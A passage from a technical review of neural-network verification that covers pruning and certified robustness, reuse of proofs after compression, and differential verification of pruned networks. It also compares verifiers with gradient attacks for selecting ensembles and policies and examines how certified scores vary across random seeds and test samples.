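| | Replaced by lines | 74.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
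| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ε = 2/255 | Original | 84.9% | 68.1% | 1.3% |
| | Set to zero | 81.9% | 64.5% | 1.1% |
| | Replaced by lines | 62.2% | 47.7% | 39.1% |

This is a good tradeoff on digits, where a developer loses 0.6 points of accuracy and gains a guarantee on 82% of images. On the seven-layer network, the developer loses almost 23 points. Setting neurons to zero lowered that network's certified accuracy only from 13 images in 1,000 to 11, a difference too small to be good evidence that pruning does harm.

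Much of the benefit comes from choosing the right neurons. On the four-layer network, Chen and colleagues also tried setting undecided, unimportant neurons to zero instead of replacing them with lines. Certified accuracy was 48.4%, about six points higher than when they chose neurons by importance alone. Replacing the neurons with lines added another two points.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of controllers, proves that pruning by itself can only improve a certificate based on how fast the network's output can change. Retraining can undo the improvement by making the remaining weights larger.

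However, the certificate is only an upper bound on sensitivity, so pruning can lower the bound while raising the actual sensitivity. Suppose a network outputs p − q, where p and q both equal max(x, 0), so the output is always zero. Deleting q reduces, from 2 to 1, a bound that adds up the sizes of the weights, but the output now rises with x when x is positive. Pruning can also make a controller insensitive by leaving it unable to do its task. In the paper's experiments with simulated walking robots, robustness on one task rose until about 40% pruning before ordinary performance began to suffer. On another task, robustness rose at first and then collapsed past 50%.

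### Reusing the first proof

Verifying the original network before pruning it leaves a record of why each case produced no counterexample. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) uses that record to shorten the proof for the pruned network.

They keep a set of "minimal unsat cores" from the first proof. A core is a combination of neurons' on/off states that can't occur together with P and Q, and it is minimal if dropping any one state would remove the contradiction. Suppose a network outputs y = h₁ + h₂ + 0.1h₃, where h₃ never exceeds 5, and Q requires y to be at least 2. If neurons 1 and 2 are both off, y is at most 0.5, whatever neuron 3 does. The core is "1 off, 2 off", and it rules out both the case where neuron 3 is on and the case where it is off.

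The second proof then goes as follows:

1. Take each core from the first proof and check whether it is still a contradiction in the compressed network.
2. If it is, skip every case that contains it.
3. If it isn't, search only the cases that contain it.

If compression changes the weight 0.1 to 0.125, y is at most 0.625 and the core holds. If the weight becomes 0.5, y could reach 2.5, so the solver has to analyze neuron 3 as well. An outdated core can therefore slow the solver down but can't produce a false proof. When the original query was SAT, the program starts from the case that contained the old counterexample and works outwards.

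Li and Li tested this on pruned networks and on quantized ones, which store weights with less precision (for example, −2.35 as −2.4). For the 45 aircraft networks, at least 90% of the cores in every proof survived quantization, and the second proof was on average 14.1 times faster than starting from scratch. Of the previously unanswered queries, 34.2% now got an answer.

Pruning disturbed the proofs more. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small digit-recognition networks and checked each network on four images. At least 80% of the cores survived in 47.2% of cases, but at most 20% did in 16.7% of cases. The average speed-up was 9.2 times, although three queries took much longer than before.

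Li and Li measured these speed-ups against a plain solver they wrote themselves, not against a leading verifier. In describing a pruned network, they also assume that the surviving weights keep their values. Retraining changes all of those weights, so a developer who prunes heavily and then retrains should expect to lose more of the cores.

### Comparing the two networks directly

Repeating the old checks on a pruned network verifies only the properties that somebody specified. A pruned aircraft controller could pass every safety query that the original passed and still give different advice in encounters that no query covers. To rule that out, the developer has to compare the two networks directly.

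One way to compare the pruned network with the original is to combine both in a single query, as the earlier methods for pairs do. But fast bounding methods treat the two outputs as if they could vary separately. If the original computes 2x, the pruned network computes 1.9x, and x lies between 0 and 10, the outputs range from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 19. Treating these ranges separately allows a difference of up to 20, although the real difference, 0.1x, is at most 1.

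Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers. If x and x′ are the values entering a layer in the two networks, and W and W′ are the layer's weights, then

Wx − W′x′ = W(x − x′) + (W − W′)x′

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by this layer's changed weights. If the weights changed little, both terms stay small. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit with two copies of the same network. Tracking the difference gives a bound of zero, while bounding each copy separately leaves a gap that grows from layer to layer.

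*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool built on this principle, and uses it to compare original networks with pruned versions, some of them retrained. VeryDiff can pad a layer with zeros where pruning has removed neurons. On the aircraft networks, it proved that the outputs stay within a set distance of each other for 150 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved this for 121. On digit networks, the counts were 352 for VeryDiff and 175 for α,β-CROWN. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62, so a developer who expects the networks to differ might run it first.

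A proved bound on the difference also makes it possible to verify the small network and still use the large one. The 2τ rule from *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* applies in this direction too. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, the original is robust in an ε-ball when the pruned network's correct label leads by more than 2τ throughout the ball. With τ = 0.3, a lead of at least 1 in the pruned network means a lead of at least 0.4 in the original.

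For classifiers, a developer might prefer a proof that the pruned network always gives the same label as the original. Such a proof is usually impossible over a large region, because somewhere in it two labels are nearly tied and even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the network picks. Tracking the difference between the two networks doesn't help with this kind of query either, and it slowed the verifier down in tests by Teuber and colleagues.

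They therefore propose a weaker condition, that the pruned network must give the same label wherever the original is at least δ confident. At that confidence, the top score leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, so the scores can shift somewhat without changing the label. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. For three networks, neither tool could prove a match below a confidence of 99.99999%, so any guarantee for them covers only inputs on which the original is at least that confident. The condition also relies on the original being right when it is confident, because the pruned network must repeat its confident mistakes.

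Li, Song and Li (2026) object in *SimCert* that a single input can make a pruned network fail such comparisons, much as Marzari and colleagues objected to strict filters. SimCert instead guarantees that the outputs stay close on at least a given share of a region. So far, the guaranteed share can be far too low. In one worked example, the method certifies closeness on 23.6% of inputs, up from 13.9% with an older formula, but solving the example by hand with the same bounds on the difference between outputs guarantees closeness on about 78%.

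## What formal checks find that accuracy tests and attacks miss, and at what cost

A verifier takes much more computing time than an accuracy test or a gradient attack. The extra time is worthwhile only if the results change which networks a developer keeps, or if the verifier proves something that a faster test can't.

### Accuracy and verification as rankings

In their ensemble study, Amir and colleagues list the accuracy and uniqueness score of all 20 networks. The table compares the two rankings at ε = 0.02. A rank correlation of 1 means the five members have the same order in both rankings, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

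| Ensemble | Most accurate member | Its place by uniqueness score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, N1–N5 | N2 (96.55%) | Last | 0 |
| Digits, N6–N10 | N8 (96.57%) | Third | 0.3 |
| Clothing, N11–N15 | N13 (87.53%) | Last | −0.5 |
| Clothing, N16–N20 | N18 (87.35%) | First | 0.8 |

The average correlation is 0.15, so accuracy was a poor guide to which networks share errors, though with five networks per ensemble any one of these correlations could be due to chance. Accuracy also barely separated the ten digit-recognition networks, which were within 0.28 percentage points of each other. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.18 points.

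The two full digit ensembles differ more clearly. N1 to N5 together were 97.8% accurate and N6 to N10 were 97.3% accurate, a gap that is probably not just noise. But the average uniqueness score, over all members and all six values of ε, was 55% for the first ensemble and 77% for the second. The first ensemble is therefore the better choice for clean images. The second may be better for disturbed images, but the evidence for this is weak because the uniqueness scores come only from images of zeros.

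### Attacks on pairs of networks

A gradient attack can also search for shared errors. An ordinary attack on an averaged ensemble may succeed by fooling one member by a wide margin, so Amir and colleagues wrote attacks that have to fool both networks in a pair. For each network, they take the correct label's lead x over a wrong label. They keep x if it is positive, replace it with eˣ − 1 if it is negative, and search for an input that lowers the sum of the results for the two networks. Suppose the leads are 2 and −3, so only the second network is wrong. Lowering the first lead slightly reduces the sum about 20 times as much as lowering the second by the same amount, which steers the search towards the network that is still right.

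They ran three versions on all 45 pairs in each dataset, with 200 agreement points and six values of ε, which makes 108,000 searches per method.

| Method | Shared errors, digits | Shared errors, clothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, runner-up label | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Many steps, runner-up label | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
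| Verifier, runner-up label | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

The best attack found 55% as many shared errors as the verifier, and a third as many on digits. The true gap could be larger, because this attack accepted any wrong label, while the verifier checked only the runner-up label and so missed some errors.

But the order of the scores matters more than the counts when selecting ensemble members. All three attacks and the verifier gave N2 the lowest uniqueness score in its ensemble at every ε from 0.02 to 0.06. At ε = 0.02, the best attack also ranked N5 second to last, and Amir and colleagues chose to replace N2 and N5. In the second clothing ensemble, this attack and the verifier both ranked N20 as the weakest member and N18 as the strongest at that ε. A developer with only this attack would have started by removing the same networks as one with the verifier.

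The attack did much worse at estimating how often networks err together. It gave the two digit-recognition ensembles average scores of 83% and 93%, compared with the verifier's 55% and 77%. Amir and colleagues argue that such optimistic scores make it harder to tell good ensembles from bad ones. In the first clothing-recognition ensemble, where the members' scores were close together, the attack and the verifier identified different members as the weakest at five of the six values of ε. But the study doesn't report the robust accuracy of any ensemble built from the attack's scores, so it doesn't show that the verifier leads to better ensembles. The attack also wasn't much faster here, since both methods typically took a few seconds on networks this small.

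### Attacks on robot policies

On the robot policies, Amir and colleagues compared the verifier with a single attack, which found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations.

| Training algorithm | Violations, attack | Violations, verifier | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |

In this case, the violations that the attack missed would change the conclusion about which policies are safer. Verification showed that DDQN and Reinforce policies were equally prone to collisions, while the attack results make DDQN look much safer.

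The attack was weak. It started once, from the centre of the permitted region, and took 40 steps that each changed an input by 0.01, so no input could move by more than 0.4. That was just enough to cover the full range of a distance reading, from 0.2 to 1. But the angle to the target ranges from 0 to 1, so the attack could not test angle values below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several random starting points and a few more steps would have removed this limit with little extra computation.

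Even this attack could greatly reduce the amount of verification a strict filter needs. It found violations in 1,421 of the 2,340 collision queries, and one violation is enough to reject a policy. The verifier then needs to check only the policies for which the attack found nothing. Those checks are still necessary because a failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

### Attacks and samples in place of disagreement queries

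To select networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs, the method needs the largest gap between each pair's outputs. Amir and colleagues estimated these gaps with less computation in two ways, using gradient attacks and 1,000 random inputs from the new region, and then applied the same three removal rules as before. When they used the gaps found by the verifier, every rule left only good networks in every batch.

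| Batch | Only good networks left, attack | Only good networks left, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | With no rule | With every rule |
| Mountain Car | With no rule | Not with every rule |
| Aurora, short training | With two of three rules | Not with every rule |
| Aurora, long training | With every rule | With every rule |
| Arithmetic | Not tested | With every rule |

The attacks did well on Aurora, where the distance is simply the difference between two outputs. In the short-training batch, an attack with many steps found the same gap as the verifier for 104 of the 120 pairs. Using this attack with the largest-jump rule still left one poor network in the pool.

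For Cartpole and Mountain Car, the distance counts only inputs at which neither network pushes left, or neither pushes right. An attack must satisfy this condition while also finding a large gap, so Amir and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever an output had the wrong sign. For 47 of the 120 Mountain Car pairs, the attack didn't find acceptable inputs for both directions. A verifier handles such a condition easily, by adding it to the query. The comparison therefore shows that verification has an advantage for this unusual distance, but attacks might have done much better with a plain difference.

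Random sampling did better than the attack on Cartpole. With the 25% rule, it kept networks 6, 7 and 9, the same three that the verifier selected. This required running 16 networks on 1,000 inputs. Sampling did badly on Mountain Car, where more than a third of the pairs produced no output below zero on any sample, so one half of the distance was missing. The largest-jump rule then kept 12 of the 16 networks, including at least two poor ones.

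Sampling can also measure average disagreement instead of the largest gap. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), which estimates error rates from disagreement, gives a reason to expect this to work, at least when the networks are well calibrated. Amir and colleagues tried something similar on Cartpole. They ran all 560 possible groups of three networks on 10,000 random inputs and picked the group whose outputs varied least. That group included network 8, which does poorly in the new region. This is one failure on one task, so it is weak evidence of how often average disagreement would pick the wrong networks.

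### Stronger searches

These comparisons all use quick attacks or small samples, while a careful tester would start an attack from many random points. The annual verifier competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence on thorough searches.

One set of queries concerns two small vision transformers, which classify photographs using the same kind of layers as language models. The α,β-CROWN team first attacked each image from 1,000 random starting points with 100 steps each, for a total of up to 100,000 steps, compared with 40 in the robot study. They dropped the images on which the attack succeeded and those that were very easy to verify, leaving 200. The best verifier proved robustness for 125 of these. No verifier found a counterexample that the attack had missed,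 although the 75 unsettled images may still have counterexamples.

A strong attack can miss counterexamples when somebody has hidden them. The competition included 50 queries from SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, and NeuralSAT found them for 30. But NeuralSAT wrongly returned UNSAT on 12, and another verifier, CORA, did so on 18. The scoring table counts these wrong answers as solved. Networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples are a poor guide to ordinary ones, but they matter to anyone who receives a network from a source they don't trust.

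The competition also included SobolBox, which relies on sampling. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, improves the most promising ones with a local search, and reports UNSAT if it finds no counterexample. The table compares its successes with the number of counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

| Queries | Inputs | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|
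| Lattice networks | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 43 |
| Image generators | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 647 | 215 |
| Logic formulas | 2–100 | 50 | 10 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 23 | 15 |

Sampling nearly matched verification on networks with up to five inputs but usually did much worse on larger ones. The logic formulas are especially hard for sampling because every input in a counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1. On the sentence classifiers, the organisers counted 403 wrong answers from SobolBox in the scoring that allowed for rounding errors. In most of these cases, SobolBox must have found no counterexample and reported that none existed.

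Cartpole has four inputs and Mountain Car has two, so a better-designed sampling method would probably do nearly as well as the verifier on those tasks. The robot policies have nine inputs, the arithmetic networks ten and Aurora 30, so a search could miss something more easily.

### What a timeout counts as

Verifiers leave some queries unanswered, and each method treats these differently.

| Method | What a timeout counts as | Effect |
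|---|---|---|
| Removing redundant neurons | The neuron stays | The network may be larger than necessary |
| Certified robustness | Not certified | The score may be too low |
| Uniqueness score | No shared error | The score may be too high |
| Rates of endless turning in robots | Left out | The rate may be too high or too low |
| Disagreement score | No stated rule | Unclear |

The first two rules are cautious because a timeout cannot create a false guarantee, but the rule for uniqueness scores is incautious and favors networks that are hard to verify. A developer could easily compute the score twice, once counting timeouts as shared errors and once not, and trust a ranking only if both scores produce it.

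Violation rates that leave out timeouts can also mislead. In the robot study, about 29% of the queries about full turns ended without an answer. Amir and colleagues report that 44.8% of the settled DDQN queries were violations, compared with 30.7% for Reinforce. But 270 of the 520 DDQN queries and 113 of the 520 Reinforce queries were unsettled. Depending on the answers to those queries, the true rate is between 22% and 73% for DDQN and between 24% and 46% for Reinforce, so Reinforce could have the higher rate.

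The published binary search for disagreement scores has no step for handling a query that times out. This made little difference because only 12 of the 24,000 Aurora queries timed out, and none did in the other tasks.

### How the cost grows

Pairs are much easier to check than whole ensembles (in the digit experiment, about 1% of the pair queries timed out, compared with 35%), but a pool of n networks has

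n(n − 1) / 2

of them, so ten times as many networks means roughly 100 times as many pairs.

| Networks in the pool | Pairs | Queries at 200 points and six values of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 54,000 |
| 16 | 120 | 144,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5.9 million |
| 780 | 303,810 | 365 million |

If just 1% of the 54,000 queries for ten networks run to the two-hour limit, those 540 queries take 45 days of machine time. At the same rate, the timeouts alone for 100 networks would take more than 13 years. The queries are independent, so many machines can share them, and a shorter time limit would save most of this time but leave more queries unanswered. By contrast, the number of queries needed to check each controller against fixed rules grows only in proportion to the number of controllers. Checking 780 robot policies against six rules took 4,680 queries.

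Ensemble selection requires checking only some pairs of networks. With 100 networks and an ensemble of five, the first swap requires checking the ten pairs inside the ensemble and the 380 pairs between the four remaining members and the 95 networks outside the ensemble. Each later swap adds about 95 pairs, because most of the earlier results still apply. Selecting for agreement requires checking all 4,950 pairs, because it starts with the whole pool.

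Any error that two networks share in a small ε-ball also lies in every larger ball around the same point. A binary search can therefore find the smallest of the six values of ε at which they share an error, if there is one. This takes at most three queries instead of six, as long as none of them times out.

The study of unfamiliar inputs seems to have used many more queries than necessary. The Cartpole experiment used 48,000 queries, or 400 for each of the 120 pairs, and the arithmetic experiment used 51 per pair. A binary search narrows a range by a factor of about 1,000 in ten queries, so Amir and colleagues may have tested a long list of fixed gaps instead. They ran everything on single processors with at most 2 GB of memory, and more than 96% of the arithmetic queries finished within an hour.

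### Reusing work between queries

A verifier can also save the facts it proves in one query and reuse them in related ones. Elsaleh and colleagues, who sped up the spacecraft-docking queries this way, used the same method to find the largest ε at which an image's label can't change. Each query can reuse whatever the verifier proved for a larger ε.

They tried this with 1,000 test images on a digit-recognition network that has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. More than 80% of the images remained unsolved, even though the network is small.

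The saved facts can be reused only when the network is the same and the new query is at least as strict in both P and Q. Selection queries often meet this condition. For a given pair of networks, requiring outputs to be at least 8 apart is stricter than requiring them to be at least 5 apart, so facts saved from the query at 5 would help with the query at 8. They could not be reused for a different pair. Elsaleh and colleagues didn't test their method on selection, and a speed-up of less than a factor of two would not much change which pools are practical to check.

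### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

The digit classifiers and robot policies in the selection studies have only about 30 ReLUs each. Verifiers can now resolve some queries about networks thousands of times larger. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results from Kaulen and colleagues' report.

| Network | Parameters | What the queries check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | Label under small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |
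| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | Whether a generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 21 of 21 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Label under small changes | 175 of 200 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label under small changes | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label under changes of up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safety rules over wide regions | 186 of 186 |

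Verifiers can't necessarily check every property of a network as large as VGG16, the largest in the competition. Each VGG16 query concerns only small changes to a single photograph, which leave most ReLUs permanently on or off. The image generators have only five inputs. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet 75 queries about them went unsolved, partly because the α,β-CROWN team had removed the easy ones and partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

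Ensemble selection involves checking small changes to single images, so it could probably use much larger networks than the 2022 study did. Selecting for agreement involves checking a whole region of unfamiliar inputs and is closer to the aircraft queries. Those queries have become much easier to solve. Some originally took days or never finished, but three verifiers now solve all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers now tend to compute their bounds on graphics processors, which the selection studies did not use.

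### Who produced the evidence

Guy Amir and Guy Katz, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, co-wrote all three selection studies. Katz also helped create Marabou, the verifier used in all three, and co-wrote the work on removing neurons with Marabou and on reusing facts between queries. The same group designed the selection methods, chose the tasks, and wrote or configured the attacks they were compared against. This is normal for a new method, but researchers rarely put as much effort into a competing method as into their own. The single starting point in the robot study is an example.

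The evidence from other groups mostly concerns related questions. Serra and colleagues used a different kind of solver to show that networks contain provably redundant neurons, and Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh showed that certified bounds can improve an ensemble's weights. The competition tests verifiers on shared hardware, although the α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the query sets on which its tool came first. None of this work tests whether selecting networks by uniqueness or disagreement scores yields better networks than selecting them with a strong attack.

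Amir and colleagues have published the code and benchmarks for all three studies, so another group could test this. It would need to train new pools, select networks separately by accuracy, by an attack with many random starts and by a verifier, and then compare how the chosen networks perform.

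## Whether a high certified score holds on new inputs

A developer who keeps the network with the highest certified score usually hopes it will also be the most robust on unverified inputs. Verifying a single input can take minutes, so the score often comes from only a hundred or so inputs. When the developer picks the highest-scoring of several networks, its score tends to overestimate how robust it will be on other inputs.

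### Ten seeds on digits and Martian frost

Le and Cao tested how well such scores hold on new inputs, using the ten MNIST networks from the first section and ten more trained to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed. Training stopped when a network reached a set accuracy on the test data (99.4% for digits and 84% for frost), so the ten networks for each dataset were about equally accurate.

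They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs at several values of ε, with a limit of five minutes per input. To check whether a seed that scores high on some inputs also scores high on others, they compared each network's score on the first 50 inputs with its score on the last 50. A correlation of 1 between the two scores means that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other.

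| Dataset | ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
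| | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on digits and 0.198 points on frost, but the highest and lowest certified robustness scores among the digit networks were 83 points apart.

The choice of ε accounts for some of this spread. On digits, the average score falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε. A network that loses its certificates at an ε 0.001 larger than average would therefore score about 30 points higher, or roughly one standard deviation. All ten networks would score close to 100% at a much smaller ε and close to zero at a much larger one. The networks may therefore differ much less in the size of disturbance they withstand than in their scores at one ε.

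### The case against picking the best seed

Le and Cao argue that a developer shouldn't just keep the seed with the highest certified robustness, because that tunes the seed on the same inputs used to compute the final score. They also doubt that a network has learned the structure of its task if a different seed can change its score so much. The frost results suggest that seed's advantage may disappear on other inputs.

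However, a proof about a network holds no matter how the developer came to choose that network. If a verifier proves that a network's label can't change around 90 of 100 images, this is true of those 90 images even if the developer tried a thousand seeds first. Selection puts only the forecast for unchecked inputs at risk. (This assumes a sound verifier. In *SoundnessBench*, a bug in α,β-CROWN produced the same false proofs for one network with all five random seeds, so running the verifier again would not have exposed it.)

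The objection is more serious for researchers who compare training methods than for a developer, who deploys one particular network and doesn't need the next training run to turn out as well. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The papers' largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. If a gain comes from a lucky seed, it is weak evidence that the method is better.

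Differences between seeds may also be due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) studied this for accuracy by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and comparing their results on two halves of the test set. The top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points on the test set, but Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.033 points on unlimited data from the same source, so nearly all the variation was luck with particular test images.

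Le and Cao doubt that luck with the test images can explain the much larger variation in certified robustness, and the high correlations on digits support them. But this weakens their case against selection, because if some seeds really do produce better networks, a developer gains by choosing one of those. Large variation between seeds makes it risky to train a single network, but it helps a developer who can train ten and choose among them.

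### How much of a lead carries over

If scores on the two halves have equal spread and are linearly related, a network's expected lead over the average on the second half is its lead on the first half times the correlation. The correlation is 0.311 for the frost networks, so one that scores two standard deviations above average on the first half should score about 0.62 standard deviations above average on the second. For the digit networks, the correlation is 0.966 and the expected lead is 1.93 standard deviations.

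To convert these leads into percentage points, we need the spread on 50 inputs, while the table gives the spread on all 100. If each half has standard deviation s and the correlation is r, the standard deviation on all the inputs is

s · √((1 + r)/2)

This makes s about 7.3 points for frost at ε = 0.0006 and 20.7 points for digits at ε = 0.008. The best of ten networks is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, if the scores are roughly normal. Choosing the best network on one half should therefore gain about 3.5 points on the other half for frost, where the correlation is weak, and about 30 points for digits.

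That correlation is itself very uncertain, because it comes from only ten networks. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n networks, and then convert the ends of the interval back. With r = 0.311 and n = 10, z is 0.32 ± 0.74, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. The true correlation could be strong, or there could be none at all.

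The value of 0.311 is also the lowest of the six frost correlations, which average 0.55, so quoting it alone overstates the problem. For the lowest digit correlation, 0.966, the interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.99. The two datasets probably differ, but ten networks are too few to establish by how much.

### Too few inputs, or the wrong ones

Small samples may explain much of the weak correlation on frost. Suppose ten networks all had exactly the same 62% chance of a certificate on each input, independently of one another. Their scores on 100 inputs would still vary, with a standard deviation of

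√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 4.9 points

The measured figure for frost at ε = 0.0006 was 5.9 points, so chance could account for most of it. For digits at ε = 0.007, chance would produce about 5 points and the measured figure was 28.9. (The calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance, because images that are easy or hard for every network add less variation.)

The same example shows the bias that comes from choosing the network with the highest score. The best of the ten identical networks would score nearly 70% on average but 62% on new inputs, so a developer who reported the higher score would overstate the network's performance by about seven points.

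More inputs would make the ranking more reliable. If each set were k times as large, a standard formula from test theory predicts a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 1,000 inputs in each set instead of 50, k would be 20, and a correlation of 0.311 would rise to 0.90. Le and Cao write that more test data is unlikely to solve the problem of variance between seeds. More data would still help a developer find out which networks are better, even though it wouldn't make them more alike.

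A single network's score can be fairly stable with only 1,000 inputs. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 52% on 1,000 test images and 51.44% on all 10,000.

A sample also has to be representative, and the first inputs in a file may not be. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 test images. That network and five others trained the same way averaged 14.1% in the main results, which are not limited to those images. The gap is more than five times the standard error for 500 images, so the first 500 were probably harder than the rest, as can happen when a test set is sorted by subject. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255,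 the corresponding figures were both 64.4%.

Le and Cao also split the first 100 inputs into halves in order. If neighbouring Mars pictures show similar terrain, the halves may contain different kinds of scene, which could lower the correlation. In the ensemble experiments, robustness on one type of clothing didn't carry over to another. A random split, or the average of many random splits, would remove the effect of order.

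### Networks trained for certification

Le and Cao trained their networks normally, with no step to make them robust. Certified training, which directly improves a guaranteed bound, seems to give much steadier results. De Palma trained networks four to six times with each of several such methods, and the 95% intervals for average certified accuracy were never wider than ±0.85 points. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points across three seeds.

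This weakens Le and Cao's comparison with the 11 papers. Those papers propose ways to make networks more certifiable, and a spread of 28.9 points among ordinary digit networks may be a poor guide to how much results vary with those methods. A fairer test would repeat each paper's own training with several seeds. For the same reason, a developer who uses certified training probably has little to gain from picking the best seed.

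Choosing between training settings can still inflate a certified score. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, including the learning rate and the weight given to the certified bound. They first tuned the settings on the test set, a practice they call common in the field and clearly problematic. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images for tuning and the test set only for the final scores.

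Kaulen and colleagues compared the results by Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network in the search beats on accuracy or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. At ε = 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set were better in every case, and at 8/255 they were better almost everywhere. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods do on new data. Some of the gap may instead come from setting aside a fifth of the training images, which leaves fewer to learn from unless the developer retrains on all of them afterwards.

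They also retrained the winning combinations with three seeds each. Some that had been on the Pareto front were now worse than others on both measures, so their first results had been due partly to luck.

Tuning on a noisy score causes similar problems outside verification. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of published tuning runs. Among runs that had found a noticeable improvement on test data at some point, continuing to tune did no harm in about 60%. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on test data than the first or default settings.

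### Hard to verify or easy to fool

Timeouts can give a network a low certified score even if it isn't fragile. De Palma's comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture is an extreme case. One network had adversarial training, while the other had certified training and also learned to imitate the first network's internal values. The comparison used AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, with ε = 2/255.

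| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The adversarially trained network resisted the attack on slightly more images, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. These results don't show which network is more robust, because the attack may have missed many of the adversarially trained network's weaknesses. The other network is the better choice for a developer who needs proofs.

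The same doubt applies to the seeds. Le and Cao report how many inputs the verifier certified, but not how many of the others timed out and how many had counterexamples. A low-scoring digit network could therefore be easy to fool or just hard to verify. The high correlation between halves doesn't show which, because a network that is hard to verify on the first 50 digits will probably be hard to verify on the next 50 too.

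Timeouts are less of a problem for networks with certified training, but they can still leave it unclear which network is better, as with the standard and wider CIFAR-10 networks in the first section. Across the three such pairs that Ladner and colleagues report, only 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out, but either network in each pair could still have the higher robust accuracy.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by recording timeouts and counterexamples separately. A strong attack on the inputs that timed out will reveal some of the fragile ones. One candidate is more robust than another on the tested inputs if its certified share is higher than the other's certified and undecided shares combined.

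### Selecting on one set and reporting on another

A developer can choose the best-scoring network and still report an honest score by using separate inputs for the two jobs:

1. Draw two random sets of labelled inputs that played no part in training, including the decision about when to stop.
2. Verify every candidate on the first set and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Verify only that network on the second set, and report the new score with its margin of error.

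The score from step 2 is biased upwards because the developer used it to pick the network. The score from step 3 played no part in that choice, and Schneider and colleagues also note that a separate test set gives an unbiased estimate. But a developer who dislikes the second score and goes back to pick another network has used the second set for selection too, and needs a third set to get an unbiased score.

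Le and Cao's experiment didn't fully meet the first condition, because they used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training and then verified inputs from the same set. This probably made little difference to their results, since the networks' certified scores varied much more than their accuracy.

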